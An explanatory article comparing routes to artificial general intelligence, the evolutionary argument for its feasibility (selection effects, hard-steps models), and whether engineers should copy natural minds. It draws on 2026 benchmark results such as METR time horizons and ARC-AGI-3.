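# Routes to artificial general intelligence, and why few researchers take the developmental one

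## What a route to general machine intelligence is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and perform roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can. Computer scientists have pursued the idea since the 1940s, well before it had that name. A route to AGI is a strategy for building such a machine, and routes differ in where their builders expect its abilities to come from.

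On the scaling route, the dominant one, engineers train a very large network on text, images and code that people have produced, and the machine gets most of its abilities from that data. Evolutionary search generates many variant designs and keeps the better ones over many generations. Whole-brain emulation copies the abilities of a particular brain. Augmentation first makes people more intelligent, on the theory that they would then build the machine sooner or better. The developmental approach, which goes back to the "child machine" that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, starts with a limited learner that gains its abilities through its own activity and through teaching.

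It is hard to tell which route a project is on from its techniques, because different routes can share them. An evolutionary search can produce neural networks, and a robot that learns like an infant may use the same learning rule as a commercial chatbot. Two systems with identical architecture are on different routes if one learned French from a billion scraped sentences and the other learned it from people talking to it.

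### The dispute over the term

Researchers have never agreed on what AGI means. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a survey some twenty years ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence from the technical literature. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, people argued over whether what the model had done counted as AGI, though hardly anyone disputed that it had done it.

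Part of the difficulty in defining general machine intelligence is choosing a human standard to measure it against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in 2014 for The Conversation, defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, described in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), instead requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and that there is no standard list of tasks or agreed way to combine the scores. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human intelligence isn't truly general, so a definition based on it can't be either. This is true, but a definition can still require the range of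 tasks humans manage without claiming that humans manage everything. The lack of a standard measure is the more serious objection, because it lets two careful people disagree about whether a given system has reached the threshold.

Another disagreement affects the choice of route. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that benchmarks measure skill, and that enough training data can give a system skill without any general capacity to reason. On that view, a machine could perform a huge range of tasks and still fail the "learn" half of the definition. People also often confuse human-like intelligence with human-level intelligence. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) defines the first as working by processes comparable to ours and the second as doing as well as we do by whatever means. Neither implies the other. A brain emulation would aim at both, while the scaling route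 needs only human-level intelligence.

Commercial interest makes the definition of AGI even less clear, because Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use a working definition that suits their own plans. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites speculation, including from Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI. It also cites commentators who deny that anyone will ever reach it.

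### Turing's three searches and Bostrom's five paths

The older of the two relevant classifications comes from Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, which stayed unpublished for about two decades. Near the end, he distinguished three kinds of search. In intellectual search, a single mind looks for a solution to a problem. Genetic search is evolution, in which combinations of genes arise and are selected for their survival value. Cultural search is carried out by a whole community, whose members learn mostly from one another.

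In *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks reads the three kinds of search as ways to build intelligent systems. He matches intellectual search with classical AI and cultural search with developmental robotics, in which a robot learns from social contact. He has a stake in that reading because he based about twenty-five years of his own work partly on the idea of cultural search. He also notes that Turing did not propose mechanizing genetic search in that report; later engineers did so.

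In the same report, Turing thought that the "sure" way to make a thinking machine was to replace a man part by part with machinery, such as cameras, microphones and wheels, and let the result learn. He rejected this plan as too slow and impractical, and suggested building a brain more or less without a body and trying it on games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. AI research largely took this second route.

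Bostrom's classification comes from a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A set of notes on that chapter, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, lists his five paths as artificial intelligence, whole-brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organizations. Biological cognition means improving human brains, for instance by genetic engineering. Networks and organizations means helping groups of people think better together.

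Turing sorted routes by the process that finds the abilities, while Bostrom sorted them by what ends up having those abilities: a program, a copied brain, a better brain, a brain with hardware attached, or a group. Bostrom was also asking how any intellect far beyond the human could arise, and the last three of his five paths don't require a thinking machine. Those three lead to AGI only indirectly, by producing better engineers who could build it.

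| Route | Where the abilities come from | Turing, 1948 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Human-made data, then rewards | No clean fit: part cultural, part intellectual | Artificial intelligence |
| Evolutionary search | Selection among variants | Genetic search | Artificial intelligence |
| Whole-brain emulation | A particular brain | None | Whole-brain emulation |
| Augmentation | Enhanced people | None for biology or implants; cultural for groups | Biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, networks and organizations |
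| Developmental | The system's own activity and social teaching | Cultural search | Artificial intelligence |

Turing's scheme gives the developmental route a category almost to itself. Bostrom's groups it under "AI" with evolutionary search, programs that borrow a few principles from the brain, and everything the large laboratories now do. Someone who uses Bostrom's categories can therefore compare "AI" with "emulation" without noticing that "AI" includes several quite different approaches. Scaling is hard to place in Turing's scheme, because a network trained on written text absorbs a great deal of culture, but the people who wrote the text were not talking to it.

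The categories in both lists overlap. Bostrom divided the field differently in his article for The Conversation, listing evolutionary methods separately under "brute force" and adding a path through pure mathematics, which he preferred because it would require programmers to understand what they were building. He expected attempts at whole-brain emulation to lead to brain-inspired AI before they produced a faithful copy of a person's brain. Enhanced humans could also speed up work on either machines or emulations, which *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* shows with arrows between the paths. Some years earlier, in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as the later book, Bostrom (2009) had described a spectrum from techniques with no biological model to full emulation, and had acknowledged that an unnatural or hybrid approach might well arrive first. In Turing's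 terms, a human adult is also a hybrid, the product of evolution, a culture and a good deal of private thinking.

### How the scaling route works

The scaling route is the standard of comparison for all the others. It begins with a neural network, a large mathematical function built from simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results, transforms the total and passes it on. A large language model has billions of weights or more. They start out random, so the model's output is noise at first.

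The first phase of training is pretraining. Software cuts a very large body of text into small pieces called tokens, and the network has to predict each token from the ones before it. It does so by giving every possible next token a probability. The measure of error, called the loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is about 1.39 (using natural logarithms); at 0.5 it falls to about 0.69. An algorithm then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and nudges them all slightly that way:

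new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Training repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody tells the network any grammar, geography or arithmetic, but all of these help to predict text, so weights that encode some of this knowledge lower the loss. The route is named for the bet that more weights, data and computation will keep raising ability.

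Pretraining produces a network that imitates its data well. The second phase, reinforcement learning, trains the network on the results of its own attempts. Typically the model writes many answers to a problem, a checker scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The checker may be a program that runs the model's code against tests, or a model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an account in MIT Technology Review, attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning. It also notes that the method is much harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to show, as in choosing a new research direction.

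The developer then releases the model, normally with its weights fixed. The model can use what a user typed earlier in the conversation, and many products let it keep notes in files and read them later, but changing the weights takes another training run. A child, by contrast, doesn't finish learning before starting to use what it has learned. Much of the criticism from supporters of the developmental route concerns this difference and the quantity of human data used in training.

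### Where the scaling route stands in late 2026

The route is still producing rapid gains. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch puts the advance of the best models at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. A point has no everyday meaning, so the figures show the pace of progress but not how far the models are from AGI.

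METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, offers a more tangible measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The figure describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs. METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's reading of them, which is that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse at work that calls for judgement. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations they designed useful,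 and the models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

How much of this carries over to ordinary work is in dispute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart overstates what the models can do, because tests that a machine can mark favour tidy tasks. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that by October the company's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. So a model may succeed half the time on a week-long task in a test suite, while OpenAI's agents fail more than half the time on real tasks that would take a person a few hours. Naam also claims that the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly than forecasts imply. The evidence for this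 is weaker, because OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, which would distort any trend.

Those OpenAI tasks are AI research, so they also show how far AI has taken over the work of building AI. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users, and OpenAI's researchers credit people with most of the key ideas behind its recent flagship models. Anthropic's published estimate was that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which spent eleven weeks inside the company, estimated 1.9 times the pace before October 2025 and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, used mainly as an assistant to human researchers.

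That second estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Even the low figures would affect which route succeeds first, because scaling is the only route whose unfinished products already help with the next round of work on it, and its lead widens for as long as that help continues. The same assistants could also help with work on brain scans or on robots that learn like infants, if anyone chose to use them that way.

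## What the existence of human intelligence proves

Researchers on all of these routes assume that people can build general intelligence, usually because evolution has already produced it. Evolution had no plan and no understanding of brains. Some variants left more offspring than others, and after about four billion years this process had produced humans. Engineers can plan, run tests and borrow each other's ideas, so they should be able to produce general intelligence faster. The weak point in this reasoning is that we can't tell from our existence alone how lucky evolution had to be.

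### Moravec's birds and Chalmers's premises

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared AI with heavier-than-air flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and he thought intelligent animals showed the same about intelligence. He reasoned that if something exists in nature, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult. The comparison also suggested to him that AI lacked computing power, since an aircraft with too little power for its weight is very hard to get off the ground, while with enough power even a shingle will fly. He estimated that the computers of the day were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing, and he thought electronics could close that gap in ten years.

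*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reader's reply, argued that there was no guarantee the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. The existence of human intelligence can't settle that disagreement. It shows that such intelligence is possible, as birds show that flight is possible, but not whether AI researchers are short of computing power or of ideas.

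The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did so, then people can produce human-level AI before long.

It follows that there will be such AI before long, by which Chalmers meant within centuries, unless a disaster or a decision not to build it prevents it. He thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. To make the second premise harder to reject, he specified in both premises that evolution worked mechanically and without miracles. Critics could then deny the first premise by claiming that evolution had supernatural help, relied on processes that no machine can reproduce, or was extraordinarily lucky. Chalmers still found the premise plausible.

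### Two sharper versions

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, took the possibility of luck more seriously. They also split the argument in two, according to whether engineers would repeat evolution's method. In the argument from problem difficulty, evolution serves only as a gauge of how hard the problem is, and engineers may solve it however they like:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
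2. If it did, human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, they will probably do it before too long.

In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers rerun the search itself on computers:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
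2. If it did, human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to carry out, on a human timescale, as much selection as our evolutionary past contained.

The conclusion of this version of the argument is that engineers will be able to evolve human-level intelligence in software. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that even another century of growth in computing power at the historical rate would not be enough to simply rerun evolution, so the argument works only if engineers can search far more efficiently than evolution did.

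In both arguments, "not hard" means that evolution would produce human-level intelligence fairly reliably on a planet with life, without needing failed attempts on a vast number of other planets. The rest of each argument depends on this premise. It seems safe because we naturally assume that something that happened on the only planet we have examined can't be very improbable.

### Why our own case is a biased sample

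An observation selection effect arises when a property of a thing is linked to the presence of someone to observe it. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* gives the everyday example of two queues. If the slow queue takes twice as long as the fast one, and a shopper joins each equally often, the shopper spends two-thirds of all queuing time in the slow one. The shopper is right to feel that they are usually in the slow queue, but this isn't evidence of bad luck in choosing.

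Shulman and Bostrom apply the idea to planets. Suppose first that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. Now suppose instead that workable designs for intelligence are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so that human-level intelligence develops on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. In either case, everyone who wonders about the question will find that evolution produced their ancestors.

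Most evolved traits don't raise this problem. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it, so finding it here is evidence that it isn't. Intelligence doesn't give us the same evidence, because intelligent observers would find it on their own planet however hard it was to evolve.

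### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the bias. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some suitable group, called the reference class. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you also treat your existence as evidence that favours, other things equal, theories on which more observers exist.

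Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with a coin toss. On heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. On tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Before you know your room number, SSA leaves heads and tails equally likely. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, the probability of heads rises to 100/101, because everyone would be in those rooms on heads but only one person in a hundred would be on tails. With SIA added, you start by considering tails a hundred times likelier than heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then makes heads and tails equally likely.

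If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, SSA implies that our existence alone is not evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. All such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved, so we would find ourselves on one whether that was easy or nearly impossible. Under SSA, the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve therefore needs other evidence.

SIA strongly supports the premise that intelligence is easy to evolve. If the premise is true, there should be about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as there would be if intelligence were hard to evolve, so SIA shifts the odds in its favour by that factor. Shulman and Bostrom remark that even if other evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. Our late arrival on Earth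 and the absence of visible aliens put some limit on how easy intelligence can be to evolve, but under SIA the hard hypothesis remains very unlikely.

The trouble with SIA is that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability, however small, to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Some philosophers accept that, but those who don't have to rest the case on biology.

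### Octopuses and crows

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence and everything it requires evolved at least once, among our own ancestors. Cases of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar abilities, therefore still count as evidence under SSA.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have large nervous systems and good memories, and they sometimes use tools. Moravec described a film in which an octopus, after several failed attempts to get at a lobster in a corked fishbowl, wrapped its tentacles around the bowl and pulled out the cork. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.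 Moravec also pointed out that birds do some of their cleverest learning with brain regions that mammals don't have, which suggests that birds acquired the ability separately.

Complex learning and tool use probably did not take extraordinary luck once simple nervous systems existed. Comparing animals is less useful for judging the earlier steps, because all the animals inherited the same start. Shared ancestry can make a trait look easier to evolve than it was. Eyes developed in many lineages, but all of them use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Neurons appeared only once, as far as anyone knows, and may have some lucky feature that lets brains grow more capable in every branch.

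The step from a crow's intelligence to a person's may also be difficult. A crow's brain may work in a way that doesn't extend to general intelligence, much as a superb chess program can't be adapted to other work. Humans are the only living species to have reached human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans themselves may be the reason, because they occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and caused mass extinctions, including those of all other hominids.

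### The timing of evolution

The other evidence is the timing of human evolution. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans took roughly as long to appear as the Earth stays habitable, about 4 billion years out of 5.5 billion on the figures Shulman and Bostrom use. The first period depends on biology and the second on the ageing of the Sun, so there is no obvious reason for them to be similar. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than it did here, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it typically takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, the few planets where it does evolve will often produce it late in that period. Carter concluded that intelligence is probably rare, which counts against the premise.

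The same model also limits how much luck there can have been. It treats evolution as a sequence of "hard steps". Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines these as essential steps that are unlikely to happen in the time available. The economist Robin Hanson compared them to locks. In his example, each person has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Among the successes, a lock that should take a hundred hours opens about as quickly as one that should take one hour, because anyone who took longer ran out of time and isn't counted. The hard locks therefore open at roughly even intervals, with a similar interval left over at the end.

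If n hard steps all happen within the habitable period, the chance that the last is complete by a fraction f of that period is

P = f^n

Humans arrived about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, and all of them happened within that period, the chance of finishing this early is 0.8^7, or about 21%, which is unremarkable. For twenty steps it is about 1%, and for hundreds it is negligible. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps, with at most one since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago.

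A single hard step could be enough to defeat the premise, however. The dates constrain the number of hard steps but are almost useless for telling how hard each one was, just as the opening times don't distinguish the one-hour lock from the hundred-hour lock. A single step with odds of one in 10^1000 would leave much the same record as one with odds of one in a hundred.

More recent work has not settled the matter. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) calculates that the expected time for the major transitions probably exceeds the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The calculation starts from priors meant to assume as little as possible about those times. Such priors give substantial probability to very long times, and the selection effect stops our own history from ruling them out.

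*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that there were no hard steps. On this account, humans came late because the Earth took billions of years to become fit for them, for instance by acquiring oxygen. Steps that look unique may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out or losing to the first arrival. The paper doesn't claim to have refuted the older model. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) defends a version of that model that allows for such environmental delays. Including them lowers Watson's best estimate from four hard steps to two or three.

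For AI, the important disagreement is over the last step, the origin of *Homo sapiens*. It appears in all eight lists of candidate hard steps that Mills and colleagues compiled, but they doubt that it belongs there, since other animals have nearly every ingredient of human intelligence to some degree. Watson considers the human combination of traits unlikely, because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years. His argument is slightly stronger. Competition from humans would explain why no other technological species appeared after us, but not why none appeared before. To explain that, Mills and colleagues have to assume that conditions suitable for a species like ours arose only recently.

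### Which conclusion follows

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects do not cripple the evolutionary argument. SIA strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve, while SSA gives a mixed picture, with "perhaps moderate support". They concede that, without SIA, the data are consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, but the data do eliminate many particular ways it could have been hard.

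If human intelligence depended on luck in the origin of life or of multicellular organisms, engineers building an AI wouldn't have to repeat that luck because, as Shulman notes, we already have computers. Luck in the design of neurons, or in the last steps in evolution from ape to human, would be a much more serious problem.

People often conflate three conclusions drawn from the existence of human intelligence, though they need different amounts of evidence. The most modest is that machine intelligence is possible. One case of intelligence is enough for that, however lucky it was, so the selection effect is irrelevant. The only other premises needed are that the brain is a mechanism and that people could build a machine that does what the brain does. Chalmers thinks the weight of evidence favours a mechanical brain. He measures intelligence by behaviour, which sets aside whether such a machine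 would be conscious.

The claim that machine intelligence is feasible soon is much stronger. It requires both the premise about evolution and sufficiently capable engineers. Shulman treats evolution as an upper bound on the difficulty, so if intelligent search is much faster than blind search, the task should be much easier for us. People have managed supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are hard for evolution. But evolution had enormous populations and far more time, and the speed-up may vary from one problem to another. Shulman and Bostrom warn that confidence in engineers has to come from outside the argument, and that enough of it makes the argument unnecessary. Moravec's ten-year estimate shows that an existence proof is little help in predicting when machine intelligence will arrive.

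The evolution of intelligence shows that selection is one way to produce it, but not that it is the only way or the easiest. Moravec's critic made a similar point about brains in 1976, writing that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* includes an imagined sceptic about flight, who objects that engineers might have to breed generations of crashing machines, as evolution in effect did. Engineers didn't have to, but that alone doesn't show whether the same is true of building minds.

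### What the scaling route has added since 2012

Shulman distinguished evidence about how good engineers are at solving AI problems from evidence about how hard the problems are. Progress in algorithms and hardware is evidence of engineers' ability. For the difficulty of the problems, the only completed example is biological evolution. When he and Bostrom wrote, the engineering record left plenty of room for doubt. Since then, scaling has produced models that, on METR's tests, can finish some tasks that take a person about a week. This direct evidence of what engineers can do makes the case for feasibility depend much less on evolutionary evidence such as the intelligence of octopuses. It is still incomplete, because the same kind of system often fails at messier work.

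The existence of human intelligence tells us little about how hard intelligence was to evolve. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000, and Earth is that planet. Its inhabitants would still have filled libraries and websites, and a network could learn from that text just as well as if intelligence had evolved easily. Engineers on the scaling route start with text written by intelligent beings, which evolution never had.

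The successes count somewhat against one part of the hard hypothesis, the claim that workable algorithms for intelligence are rare. Pretraining gives a single network many abilities, which would be surprising if almost no algorithms worked. The evidence would be stronger if a machine reached the same level on roughly the experience a child gets.

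## Should engineers copy natural intelligence?

A child learns to reason from a few years of experience, with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. No machine has done the same, and some researchers conclude that engineers should find out how children or animals do it and build machines that work similarly. Others think nature is a poor guide to engineering. The two camps often misunderstand each other because copying nature can mean at least five different things.

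### What there is to copy

Engineers can copy behaviour, as they already do when they pretrain a network on human text. They can copy an algorithm, such as the rule by which an animal adjusts its expectations when a reward fails to arrive. They can copy the wiring of neurons, as whole-brain emulation would do for an entire brain. Or they can copy the process that produced the mind, either development or evolution.

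Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition for years, got their layout from studies of the cat's visual cortex. Around 1960 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells there. Some cells responded to an edge at one exact place in the cat's view, others to a similar edge anywhere in a small region. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in an artificial network in 1980, alternating layers that detect small patterns with layers that ignore their exact position. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained such a network to read handwritten digits. They used backpropagation, a training method based on calculus that has no agreed counterpart in the brain. They also made units at every position share the same weights, and neurons have no known way of copying connection strengths across the cortex.

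Chess programs are based much less on biology. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining around 200 million positions a second, whereas a grandmaster looks closely at a handful of moves.

### The argument for copying

The case for imitating natural minds needs four premises:

1. Natural minds have abilities that machines lack.
2. Those abilities come from identifiable features of how natural minds work or develop.
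3. Engineers can reproduce those features at a feasible cost.
4. Reproducing them is cheaper than getting the abilities some other way.

All four conditions have to hold for the same ability at the same time. Brains may well do something clever that machines don't, but if more computing power will soon give machines the same ability for less money, engineers have no practical reason to copy it.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

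Fast learning has long been the favourite example of an ability that machines lack. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) examined a DeepMind network that had learned to play dozens of Atari video games. It had practised each game for about 924 hours, while the professional player it competed against had practised for about two. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes, the original version of the network still scored less than a tenth of what the human did. A person who knows Frostbite can also switch at once to a new aim, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, whereas the network would have needed retraining.

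The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built a benchmark around this kind of difference. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small video games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only core knowledge, the expectations about objects, agents, number and space that many psychologists think infants have from birth or soon after.

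The score depends on how many actions the machine takes compared with people who finished the same level:

level score = (human actions / machine actions)²

A machine that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets 1% for the level. A cap limits the credit for beating people, and later levels count for more than earlier ones. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it.

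When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from the same month, had already cited low scores on a preview version as a sign that AI systems lacked the autonomous learning central to human intelligence. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the conditions that ARC Prize uses to compare models, and 99.9% under conditions that suited Astra better, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

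### The dispute over the harness

The difference between those two scores comes from the harness, the software that shows a model each frame, passes on its move and controls how much of the past it can see. The foundation chose a minimal one, and in July OpenAI researchers objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The researchers let an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, keep its reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarizes a long history so the model can continue from the summary. The model's score on the public games nearly tripled.

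| Model | Games | Minimal harness | Harness that retains reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Semi-private | 0.50% | No score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The foundation had a good reason to distrust elaborate harnesses. In its early tests, a harness that researchers had built after seeing three of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. Such a result mostly measures the researchers' ingenuity. OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, are general features of its products and contain no advice about games. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score, though it still thinks a future AGI should manage with the minimal harness.

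TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair score to compare with the launch scores is Astra's 62.7%. But 99.9% is the better guide to whether machines can learn an unfamiliar game at all, because that harness kept Astra's reasoning from one move to the next, and the human testers also remembered theirs. The launch scores were produced without this, so they probably understated what the March models could do.

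In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported a score of 100% for the next version of Astra. That would be a large advance if the model used the minimal harness, but almost no advance if it used the other one.

With its reasoning retained, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing far more exploration than people, even after they began to solve the games. The baseline isn't especially demanding. It is the median among players who completed the level, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Even so, advocates of copying nature can no longer cite quick learning in small, unfamiliar worlds as something only natural minds can do.

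ARC Prize acknowledges that the rules of these games never change, that each game has a definite end, and that nothing in them happens by chance. It doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

### The gaps that remain

The claim that machines need far more data than humans can refer to either of two quantities. One is the experience a learner needs in a new task, and by that measure Astra did better than the typical successful tester. The other is everything the learner has ever taken in. A large model reads vastly more words than a child hears, which is easy to document but harder to interpret. If we count a model's pretraining, perhaps we should also count the evolution that prepared the child's brain, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other.

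Continual learning is a better-documented weakness. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden, 2025) explains why it arises. When engineers train a finished network on a new task, the algorithm changes the weights to reduce errors on that task alone. The same weights hold the network's older skills, and nothing in the new data penalizes losing them, so performance on the old tasks collapses. Experiments have shown this since the late 1980s.

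The simplest remedy is experience replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training. Brains appear to do something similar. After a rat has run through a maze, cells in its hippocampus fire again during sleep in much the same order. Erden objects that a system that learns for a lifetime would have to store and rehearse more and more examples.

It is harder to say how much this weakness limits models in practice. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, complained that you can't just tell a model something and expect it to remember (quoted in Willison 2025, *18th October 2025*). Models now partly make up for this by keeping notes. Astra recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it invented as it played, and this was enough for games that most people finish in minutes. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether notes would also be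 enough for a trade that takes people years to learn.

A person is also almost certainly cheaper to run than Astra. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a tester's brain used on a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. The price of a model run includes much besides electricity, so these figures don't give a ratio of energy use.

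Neuroscientists stress the gap in physical skill most. *Catalyzing Next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador and colleagues, 2023) proposed an "embodied Turing test", which compares an artificial animal with a living one of the same species. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. The paper describes what success would look like but does not measure how far machines fall short.

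### Where natural abilities come from

Engineers who want to copy natural intelligence have to know which of its features produce the abilities they want, and researchers who favor copying disagree about this. Lake and colleagues argued that people learn quickly because they have an intuitive grasp of physics and of other people's goals from early in life, build causal models of how things work, and recombine parts they already know. They left open whether infants are born with these abilities or acquire them soon after birth.

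NeuroAI, the research programme that Zador and colleagues promote, puts more weight on circuits. Its supporters argue that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while language and abstract thought evolved in a much shorter time. They infer that much of human intelligence depends on the older circuits, which humans share with other animals, and they want AI researchers to study those circuits directly.

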